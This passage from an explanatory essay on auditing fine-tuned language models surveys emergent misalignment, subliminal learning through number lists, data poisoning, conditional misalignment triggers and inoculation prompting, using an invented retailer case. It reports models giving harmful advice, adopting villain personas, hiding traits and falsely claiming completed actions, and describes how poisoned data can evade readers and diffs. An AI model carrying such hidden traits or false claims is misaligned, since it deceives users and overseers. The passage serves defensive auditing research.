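| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

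They then tried to repair an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction derived from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. So an auditor can't assume that a direction derived from one harmful model will detect or correct harm in another, even if both started from the same reference model.

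These results conflict less with the evidence for a shared direction than the debate suggests. Nadaf also found very similar changes in three models (a score of 0.90, against 0.11 for a random baseline), but all three were trained on advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Li and colleagues find high similarity among such models too. The disagreement is mostly about models trained on code. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in GPT-4o models trained on either insecure code or bad advice. A direction computed from average activations may mix the disposition with the format of the data, whereas a single SAE feature can be more specific. The studies also used different models, so the question remains open.

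Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model has adopted a general evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, harm did not consistently increase near the training data. The correlation between harm and distance from that data averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. This is evidence against a persona that is equally strong on all prompts, but fine-tuning could have tied a persona to certain kinds of prompt, which would produce the pattern they found.

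### Harmful features that lie close by

Another explanation is that feature directions overlap in a model's activations. A dictionary can contain far more features than the activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning data activates features that lie close to toxic ones, so strengthening those features also strengthens the toxic ones.

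The formula for the autoencoder shows how this could happen. Let m₁ be the direction of a feature for insecure code and m₂ the direction of a toxic feature, both of length 1. If training adds t·m₁ to the activations, the input to the toxic feature rises by

t (m₁ · m₂) = t cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3 (an invented value), raising the first feature by 10 raises the input to the second by 3. That may be enough to switch it on, although nothing toxic appears in the data.

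Unlike the distance measure, this account gives some indication of which data is dangerous, because it compares the data with features already known to be toxic. In the filtering experiment on Gemma-2 2B described earlier, removing the data closest to toxic features reduced misalignment more than removing random examples did, which supports the account. But most of the misaligned outputs remained, so closeness is probably only part of the explanation. The educational control is also hard for this account to explain, because the code is almost the same in both versions and should activate much the same features. The difference in harm would have to come from the different request.

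An auditor could include the expected spillover from each feature in her forecast. As with other features that move together, this would shrink the residual without making the change safer. She should therefore treat a predicted rise in a toxic feature as a warning about the dataset and keep it on the list.

### A difference in length that looked like recovery

Some reports suggest that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% within 35 training steps. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how stable such recoveries are by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

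Training on just 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on the risky advice again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and more training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

The model became misaligned before it saw any safe answers, so their length can't explain the original harm. But the experiment shows that a developer could add safe examples, see the harmful answers stop and wrongly conclude that the model had permanently recovered. An auditor should compare response lengths in the original and corrective data before accepting a claim of recovery. The experiment covers only one model, so it doesn't show that length caused the recovery in GPT-4o.

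### Texts outside the fine-tuning set

If harmful personas come from pretraining, the fine-tuning data can't fully explain them. Vetter and colleagues looked for the personas' origins in one million web documents. The pretraining data for their four models isn't public, so they used a similar open collection. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation.

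Many of the top documents described villains, manipulation or people dominating others, often on fan sites about fictional characters. Others shared only a mocking or cynical tone. This fits the idea that the model learned its harmful personas from ordinary writing, most of which nobody would call dangerous. But it isn't proof, because documents can activate a feature without having helped create it. Testing whether they did would require pretraining a model without such documents, which the researchers couldn't afford.

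To test whether the documents cause misalignment during fine-tuning, they trained each model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature, and the feature rose in 21 of 23 cases. But training on selected documents paired with suitable prompts did not make the models coherently misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had a language model write new prompts and responses inspired by the documents. Training on these produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with only 5% incoherence. In Gemma 3 27B, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the synthetic examples were inspired by random documents and the training settings were the same.

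The content of the documents therefore matters, but so does either the question-and-answer form or the style of machine-written text, and the experiment can't separate these two. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than teach the model a new one. If they are right, an auditor may find that a dataset full of villains raises a villain feature but does little harm, while ordinary-looking advice attaches the villain persona to the assistant.

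The same data can also have very different effects on different models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on the same 13 datasets and averaged Δ over all the behaviours they measured. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the Ministral figure may reflect a loss of ability, since that model also did worse on general tests. The Qwen figure may be low because the training method left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged. Even so, the gap is large enough that an auditor who has cleared a dataset for one model should repeat the check before developers use the dataset on another.

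## When the data carries a trait no reader can see

An expert can recognize insecure code by reading it. In subliminal learning, the training data may be only lists of numbers, yet a model trained on it can acquire a preference for cats. No description of the text predicts this preference, so it should appear as a residual, but whether it does depends on how the auditor compares the models and which forecast she subtracts.

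### From teacher to student

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

1. They give one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
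3. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 that pass.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on these answers without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Some students give answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Teachers can also pass on traits through code or written reasoning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, list misaligned behaviour and attitudes to politicians among the traits that have spread this way. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model, but the paper also cites transfer between different models when the teacher's questions cover a wide range of subjects.

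Human agents wrote the retailer's chats, so there was no teacher. But if the developers had asked an assistant to tidy up the agents' replies, that assistant could have been one. So an auditor should ask which model wrote or edited the data, and with what system prompt.

### Many small pushes in one direction

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student mostly learns a single steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They ran the reference model on number prompts x with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference in activations h:

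v = average of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Fine-tuning on the cat-loving teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented the student from acquiring the preference for cats.

Adding v makes the model more likely to talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which digits the model picks. The changes in digits have no meaning and depend on accidental details of the model's weights. A student with the same weights can imitate those digits by learning v, and it then also learns the preference for cats. In a different model, v's counterpart would affect the digits differently. The same mechanism explains why preferences for some animals don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on a Qwen model, adding the animal's vector never made the model name it,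 and none of these four preferences passed to the student.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the signal is accidental. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. If the numbers carried meaningful associations, such as nines standing for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer.

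But they found a single steering vector only when they had used one to create the teacher's preference. When they used a system prompt instead, training a vector on the numbers didn't reliably transmit the preference, although ordinary fine-tuning did. Blank and colleagues ran their main experiments on other models, and Hadley and Gultepe trained their vectors at a single layer, so it is still unclear how often one direction is enough.

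A more general account comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They start from evidence that the probability of a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s is approximately log-linear:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here ψ turns the training example into a vector and φ does the same for the system prompt. Most examples have a small positive or negative correlation with any given behaviour, even when the subjects are unrelated. Training on many examples with small positive correlations can produce the behaviour.

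A dataset can have a clear effect on the student even when no single example reveals the trait. Suppose each example pushes the student 0.02 units towards the trait and 1 unit in a random direction (invented figures). After 100 examples, the student has moved 2 units towards the trait, while the random pushes add up to about 10 units because they mostly cancel. After 10,000 examples, it has moved 200 units towards the trait, and the random pushes add up to only about 100.

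The same arithmetic applies to data that no teacher model wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues gave a model a system prompt to answer in Spanish, used it to score an existing preference dataset, and kept the examples that best matched the prompt. The dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected examples answered in Spanish. Such effects also transferred between model families. So even the retailer's human-written chats could carry a hidden trait if the developers had used a model to select them.

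Even a small dataset can carry a hidden trait. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested students that could learn only a steering vector. Students that saw only the teacher's chosen tokens fell well short of recovering the vector, even with tens of thousands of examples, but those that saw the teacher's full probabilities for every next token recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred. The small dataset already contained the trait, and the main obstacle to learning it from the chosen tokens was the noise from sampling one token at a time. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about small datasets if the developers trained on full probabilities.

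### When the trait fails to transfer

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. In a Qwen model, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they fully fine-tuned three open models.

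Full fine-tuning can also transmit an animal preference, given a suitable learning rate and hundreds of thousands of examples. Both June 2026 studies used about 10,000 examples, so their results don't show that full fine-tuning is safe.

A student can also acquire the trait but show little of it without the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that described the student as ChatGPT. Tested with that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers at rank 8. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% baseline. An auditor who ran the diff without the training prompt could easily conclude that the training had no effect.

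### Random numbers without a teacher

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026) showed that numbers can change a model's preference even if a random-number generator produced them. Long and Paulo took 19,990 prompts that asked for a list to be continued and filled the replies with random numbers from 0 to 999.

They first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all the numbers. Then they used influence scores to estimate how much each number in the replies pushed the model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal. Finally, they trained a new copy on the same text with 27% of the numbers masked, so those numbers stayed in the model's input but it wasn't trained to predict them.

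| Numbers masked | Answers naming elephants |
|---|---|
| None, before any training | 17% |
| 27% at random | about 18–21% |
| 27% that pushed most strongly against elephants | 80% |
| 27% that pushed most strongly towards elephants | almost 0% |

The last two models process exactly the same text. An auditor with a perfect description of that text would make the same forecast for both, but one of them would move in the opposite direction. The auditor therefore needs to know which tokens the developers trained on, as well as what the dataset contains.

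The researchers picked the numbers using questions about favourite animals, so their choice contains information that the random numbers lack. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs with different seeds. When Long and Paulo scored the numbers with the original model instead of the trained one, masking 27% raised the elephant rate only to about 25–28%. They describe the work as preliminary and are unsure why the method works. It also did not work for every animal, and the rate for polar bears barely moved.

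### Whether the trait shows up in the diff

For a dataset of numbers, the auditor's inventory would list digits, commas and a few list formats. She would have no reason to expect a change in animal features from that inventory, so if a cat feature rose by 6 points, all 6 would be residual. The check is most useful in cases like this, as long as the diff detects the rise.

One diff clearly revealed such a trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models on unrelated web text, and included a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The top words that the researchers extracted from the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included a "cozy cat coffee". GPT-5 used these results to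 work out that the training had favoured cats, and received the highest grade. But this was the only subliminal model in the study, because the researchers knew of no other open model with a reliable preference.

Hadley and Gultepe had less success with a different comparison, in which they averaged the activation changes while the models continued lists of numbers, then looked for the words those changes promoted. With steered teachers, the top words named the animal. With prompted teachers, the top words for two Llama students included "Question" and fragments of punctuation, even though Llama students of this kind named the target animal almost every time. A diff can therefore miss a trait that dominates the model's answers, which is another reason to compare the models on several kinds of text.

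The auditor may also find the largest residual on a feature other than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much each teacher's data raised the probability of 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 508 of those, an answer from the same group did. For example, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". If more serious traits behave similarly, the auditor should examine related features together and not assume that the largest residual identifies the trait.

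If one teacher has produced several datasets, the auditor has another option. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tune a separate copy of the reference model on each dataset and look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same every time. They estimate its direction as

u ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose each dataset moves the weights about 1 unit towards the trait, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 units on average towards better coding, with a variance of 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.56 for coding, so the smaller but steadier change stands out.

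The researchers recovered animal preferences this way without naming the animals in advance. Amplifying the direction made the models mention the animal in answers about other subjects. However, the calculation returns a direction even if the teacher had no hidden trait, so the auditor has to check what the direction does.

### Forecasting the trait with the reference model

A forecast doesn't have to rely on what the text means. Like the projection difference, the method in *From Data to Behavior* runs the training data through the reference model before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues average the activations at the last token of each of the n training examples, then add that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

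h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ and ã = a + αh̄

Here hᵢ is the activation for example i, a is the activation on a test question, and α controls how much of the average to add. They do this at every layer and use the resulting answers as the forecast. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
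| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and GPT-4o both predicted 0% in every case. The activation forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The hidden preference probably didn't cause most of the fall for New York, because training on normal data reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%. The method missed this general effect of fine-tuning.

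The good forecasts are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one test on the Reagan data, the forecast was 18.8% with α = 1, 21.4% with α = 2 and 3.2% with α = 3. An auditor wouldn't know the outcome, so she would have to choose α beforehand, based on earlier runs.

Average activations also appear to sometimes contain no usable signal. Hadley and Gultepe subtracted the reference model's average activations on normal numbers from those on a biased teacher's numbers, and found no sign of the animal. Gradients did somewhat better for steered teachers, pointing partly towards the animal's vector, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. For prompted teachers, the gradients showed no sign of the animal.

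Chen, Ding and colleagues suggest why gradients are hard to interpret. If Δ is the teacher's steering vector, the first training step points towards FΔ, where the matrix F measures how strongly each direction affects the predicted numbers. Parts of the trait that hardly affect the numbers almost vanish from FΔ, and adding more data doesn't recover them. Repeated training steps gradually restore them, so the finished student can resemble the teacher much more closely than you would expect from the first gradient.

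Hu and colleagues get better results by searching for a system prompt that would explain the data. For a prompt s, they measure the reference model's loss,

L(s) = average of −log P(y | x, s)

over the questions x and answers y in the dataset. In theory, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest expected loss. Their method, SALVE, first learns a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of the prompt's words. It then asks the model to put this soft prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that make the data most probable.

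SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples from the dataset and proposed prompts over many rounds, never named the animal. SALVE also doesn't need a list of suspected traits, so it is much more useful to an auditor than a method that tests one behaviour at a time.

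The method can still give false positives, because it sometimes identified the teacher's trait in data that didn't change the student. It was also less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher. A recovered prompt is therefore good evidence of what the data favours, but the auditor still has to measure how much training changed the model.

### Keeping prediction apart from approval

These methods create a problem for an auditor who sets predicted changes aside and investigates only the residuals. Training on the panda data raised the preference for pandas by 16.6 percentage points. A forecast based on the text predicts no change, so the residual is 16.6 points. The activation forecast predicts a rise of 12.4 points, which leaves a residual of 4.2. For the UK, the residual shrinks from +5.8 to −1.8 points. A perfect forecast would reduce both residuals to zero, and the auditor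 would dismiss both hidden preferences because she had predicted them.

The auditor can keep two forecasts. The first uses only what a reader can find in the data, such as its words, topics and formats. The second uses the reference model and may include anything that improves its accuracy. Only the first can give her a reason to set a change aside, and even then she should check that the change is harmless. If she used only a deliberately worse forecast, the residual would stay large, but she would lose a warning she could have had before training.

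A difference between the two forecasts can warn the auditor before training that the data may teach something its readers can't see. For pandas, the forecast change is 0 from the text and +12.4 points from the activations. Some differences will be harmless, but a large one is a reason to look for the source of the data and test the behaviour directly, even if the final residual is close to zero.

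She also must not move the trait from the second forecast into the first. Once SALVE has recovered a prompt about loving cats, she could add "numbers from a cat-loving teacher" to her inventory, and the rise in the cat feature would then match the inventory. As with the outdated bird names, an accurate description wouldn't make the change acceptable. This matters most when someone has poisoned the data, since an attacker would choose examples that look harmless to a reader.

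## Reaching and testing a verdict on each changed feature

Even a perfect forecast of what training will do leaves open whether anyone should accept the result. For a single fine-tune, the auditor can keep the two matters apart by working in this order:

1. Describe the dataset before looking at the diff, including who or what wrote it and which tokens the developers trained on.
2. Forecast each feature's change from what a reader can find in the data. Make a separate forecast with the reference model.
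3. Run both models on the same texts and divide each residual by that feature's typical error.
4. Ask two questions about each changed feature. Did the readable data predict the change? Would the change be acceptable if it appeared everywhere?
5. Test the answers, starting with the features that could do the most harm, and revise them.

| Did the data predict it? | Acceptable everywhere? | Action |
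|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Set it aside and record the evidence |
| Yes | No | Correct the data |
| No | Yes | Improve the forecast |
| No | No | Investigate it first |

The second question includes the word "everywhere" because fine-tuning often changes a model far outside the subject of the data. Before they see the diff, the developers should write down what they would accept, since it is easy to approve of whatever the model already does.

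When the auditor improves a forecast, she should add only changes that also appear in fine-tunes on harmless data. If she adds every harmless-looking surprise, almost any change will eventually count as predicted.

She should never set aside a safety-relevant feature, such as one for refusals or deception, just because its topic matches the training data. In the medical experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues, good and bad advice matched the topic equally well, but only the bad advice made the model less likely to recommend urgent care.

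Testing also costs little compared with the harm it can prevent. Suppose a feature whose topic matches the training data still has a 2% chance of reflecting a harmful disposition, and releasing a model with that disposition would cost $1 million. A $500 test that catches half of these cases prevents an average loss of $10,000 per feature tested.

### Steering or suppressing the feature

The quickest test is to add the feature's direction to the model's activations, or remove it, and see how the answers change. If suppressing a reassurance feature makes the retailer's model give more safety warnings, the feature probably helps prevent them. If nothing changes, the feature may still matter, because similar features can sustain the behaviour without it, as they did in the sleeper agent.

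A steering test also needs controls. When Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the reference model's activations into the fine-tuned model at a late layer, urgent-care recommendations partly recovered. When they copied activations the other way, the reference model's rate of these recommendations fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. Copying at an early layer brought no significant recovery, and copying at the late layer didn't raise the placebo model's rate. These results make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance to the model would have had the same effect.

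The auditor can test a feature the same way, by amplifying it in the reference model, suppressing it in the fine-tuned model, and repeating both with a random direction of the same size. She should also read some of the answers. In Qwen3 4B, copying activations at the layer where the two models differed most produced several garbled responses, so the researchers used a different layer.

Steering tests whether a feature affects behaviour, but it can't show which data changed the feature.

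### Testing far from the training data and close to it

To find out whether a change is acceptable everywhere, the auditor needs prompts unrelated to the training data. For the retailer's model, she might ask about medicines or electrical wiring. But a model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

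The effect was larger in models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chats. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt contained an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers wrapped the questions in a similar classroom request. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. In GPT-4.1, at least, the educational setting seems to have confined some of the misalignment to classroom-like prompts instead of preventing it.

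An auditor should therefore ask each question in its ordinary form, then again with the subject, format or system prompt of the training data. They should also give the untuned model the same prompts, to check whether the wording alone causes the bad answers.

### Retraining on altered data

The auditor can remove the suspected examples and, for comparison, remove the same number at random. The auditor can also remove the examples that an attribution method ranked lowest. Kowal and colleagues point out that this last removal should strengthen the trait if the ranking is sound.

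Removal often fails on ordinary fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its real training data. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold text and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods rated most responsible for it.

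For most behaviours, removing carefully chosen examples worked little better than removing random ones, with refusal the clear exception. For example, removing a chosen 10% of the data didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern".

The methods could find bad data when it was distinctive. In a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats, removing the half that a language model rated worst reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. Removing a random half reduced them only to 13.9%.

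Rosser and Lee suspect that the starting model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. Training on coding problems alone also produced the habits, although some were weaker and refusals didn't increase. A reader's attempt to replicate one of the results also supports this explanation. Rosser and Lee reported a rise from 29% to 96%, but the reader measured 69% for the starting model with a chat template, though the reader may have asked different questions.

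If the retailer's bullet-list feature still rises after the auditor removes every bulleted reply, she should try a placebo run next. Removal may be more informative for refusals. Goodfire also used it successfully on compliance with harmful requests.

The auditor can also keep the examples' content and change their format. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. An auditor who had attributed the bold text to bold text in the dataset would have been wrong about the cause, even though the content matched perfectly.

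Adding examples to a dataset tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behavior. Rosser and Lee took the examples most associated with refusal and added them to the coding-only dataset, and the refusals came back.

A retrained model must still have learned its main task, or the comparison is meaningless. One of Paulo and colleagues' models seemed to have lost its habit of citing ethical frameworks, but it resembled the starting model in every other behaviour, so the training had probably gone badly. Removing data also shortens training, so they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant. This made almost no difference, but that may not hold for other datasets.

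### Accounting for a concept during training

Deleting a chat to remove a suspicious part also removes everything else the model could have learned from it. Instead, one can keep the chat and give the model another explanation for the suspicious part. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a short system prompt during training and removing it afterwards.

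In the researchers' simplest experiment, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the prompt makes Spanish less surprising, so training does less to make the model speak it in general.

Bhalla and colleagues express the idea in terms of probabilities. Let c(x, y) measure how strongly response y to prompt x expresses the unwanted concept. An inoculation prompt P works if it changes the reference model's probabilities π₀ so that

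log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c(x, y)

where λ is the strength of the effect. With P in place, the model already favours responses that express the concept, so training gains little by teaching it to favour them more.

The auditor can therefore test a suspected concept by retraining twice, once with a prompt that describes the concept and once with a similar prompt that leaves it out. If the feature rises only in the second run, the concept probably caused the rise. Tan and colleagues made this comparison with insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code greatly reduced broad misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

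The test can also reveal that the model learned something people would miss when reading the training data. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced misalignment from training on unpopular tastes in art and music, even though nothing in the answers was malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had inferred bad intentions from those answers.

A separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), found that prompts work better if they strongly elicit the behaviour before training. An auditor can therefore compare several prompts on the reference model before starting a training run.

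Bhalla and colleagues compared inoculation with three other ways to account for a concept during preference training:

| Method | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Add a prompt that asks for the concept |
| Steering during training | Add the concept's direction to the activations |
| Reward correction | Replace the reward r with r − λs, where s scores the concept |
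| Filtering | Remove examples or tokens that express the concept |

They first planted traits such as overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins by altering the responses to 5% of the prompts. All four methods could reduce the planted traits, although removing individual tokens worked less well for traits spread across a whole response.

The results were more mixed for behaviours that the models learned from Dolci itself. Token filtering and reward correction reduced excess formatting the most. For the decline in safety, only reward correction worked fairly consistently across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of those results.

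Steering towards refusal on the preferred responses made the refusal direction less effective in the trained model. Steering the rejected responses worked better. Many of them were refusals, so steering them put less pressure on the model to learn to avoid refusing. The researchers suspect that a model can learn to work around a steering intervention. An auditor should therefore measure the behaviour as well as the feature, because training may change one without the other.

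They also targeted four behaviours that appear only on certain prompts, such as flattering users who ask about physics. The best method reduced each behaviour on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for made-up links to sensitive resources.

If a feature keeps rising despite one of these interventions, the concept may still be the cause, because the intervention may have failed. If the feature stops rising, the intervention may have affected a related concept, as happened when reducing bold text also reduced tables. The auditor can check for this by targeting an unrelated concept in another run.

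Inoculation is also more useful for finding the cause of a problem than for confirming that it is fixed. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, then found that harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring the misalignment back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with inoculation during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, where even a prompt that negated the inoculation often triggered misbehaviour.

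*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such triggers. Prompts that brought the behaviour back more strongly tended to produce activations more similar to those from the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did. An auditor could rank a large set of prompts by activation similarity and test the closest ones.

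### How many runs to pay for

A verdict based on one retrained model can easily be wrong. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten copies of GPT-4.1 against adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, changing only the random seed. Inoculation failed in one copy even without a system prompt. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the other nine never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed to be him in up to 90% of their answers.

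Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs for each condition, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. Suppose the misalignment rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (an invented figure). With one run per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of 2√2 ≈ 2.8 points, so a 5-point drop could easily be chance. Using 12 runs per condition reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points.

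Testing six features takes 36 training runs if each feature gets three runs with targeted removal and three with random removal. The auditor should therefore start with steering and prompts, which need no retraining, and retrain only for the features that could change her decision.

She can also reduce the compute each run needs, as Rosser and Lee did by training a small adapter on 1% of the data. But a random 1% of the retailer's chats would have a 55% chance of containing none of the 60 false promises about refunds. If she deliberately included all 60, they would make up about 6% of the sample instead of 0.06% of the data, so the run would probably exaggerate their effect.

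### Asking the model what changed

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own changes. Earlier work trained models to report behaviours that researchers had planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) extended this to changes that the fine-tuning may not have been meant to cause.

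Researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face and measured how much more or less readily each complied with 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks than its reference model did. The prompts covered 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained an extra module, called DAIA, that makes a fine-tuned model output whether it has become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. DAIA processes the reference model's activations and the changes from fine-tuning separately.

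The table compares its accuracy on fine-tuned models it hadn't seen with that of always giving the most common answer from the training set.

| Reference model | Categories | Most common answer | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Seen in training | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Seen in training | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | New | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | New | 51.0% | 51.9% |

DAIA contains some information, but for Gemma on new categories it is barely better than the simple baseline. Without such training, the fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing. DAIA can also describe how the answers changed. Its reports were better than those from an earlier kind of module, but they also got worse on new categories.

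Yoshida and colleagues suggest using such reports as a first check that takes little effort. An auditor could investigate any category listed as riskier in a model's report, but shouldn't clear a feature just because the report lists no change. The module's training also covered only compliance with harmful requests, so its reports would probably not mention false claims about refunds.

### Six features in the retailer's model

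The auditor has forecast the changes from the 100,000 chats and picked six features from the diff, so she can now reach a verdict on the retailer's model. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Feature | In the inventory | Predicted | Observed | Typical error | First verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 64% of replies | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 | Set aside |
| Bullet lists | Return instructions | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 | Set aside |
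| Reassurance | 44% of replies | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.02 | Set aside if tests agree |
| Requests for card numbers | 12% of replies | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Correct the data |
| Programming | None | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Improve the forecast |
| Claims to have completed an action | 3% of replies | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | Investigate first |

The features for apologies and bullet lists changed about as much as she expected, and the developers are happy to see apologies and bullet lists in any conversation, so she sets both features aside.

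The requests for card numbers also match the forecast, but no customer should type a full card number into a chat. The developers rewrite 12,000 replies so that they ask for an order number instead. After retraining, the feature no longer rises.

Nothing in the chats explains the rise in the programming feature. The auditor had estimated her forecast's typical error for this feature from fine-tunes on news articles, where the feature hardly changed. She fine-tunes a placebo model on another retailer's chats, and the feature rises by 0.05 there too. The rise has no visible effect on the answers, so she adds it to her forecast for customer-service data.

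Too much reassurance could hide a danger, even though most of the matching replies seem harmless because they tell customers that a parcel is on its way. She therefore writes 200 questions that call for a warning, half about products, such as a phone with a swollen battery, and half about other matters, such as mixing cleaning chemicals.

| Model | Answers that give the warning |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 92% |
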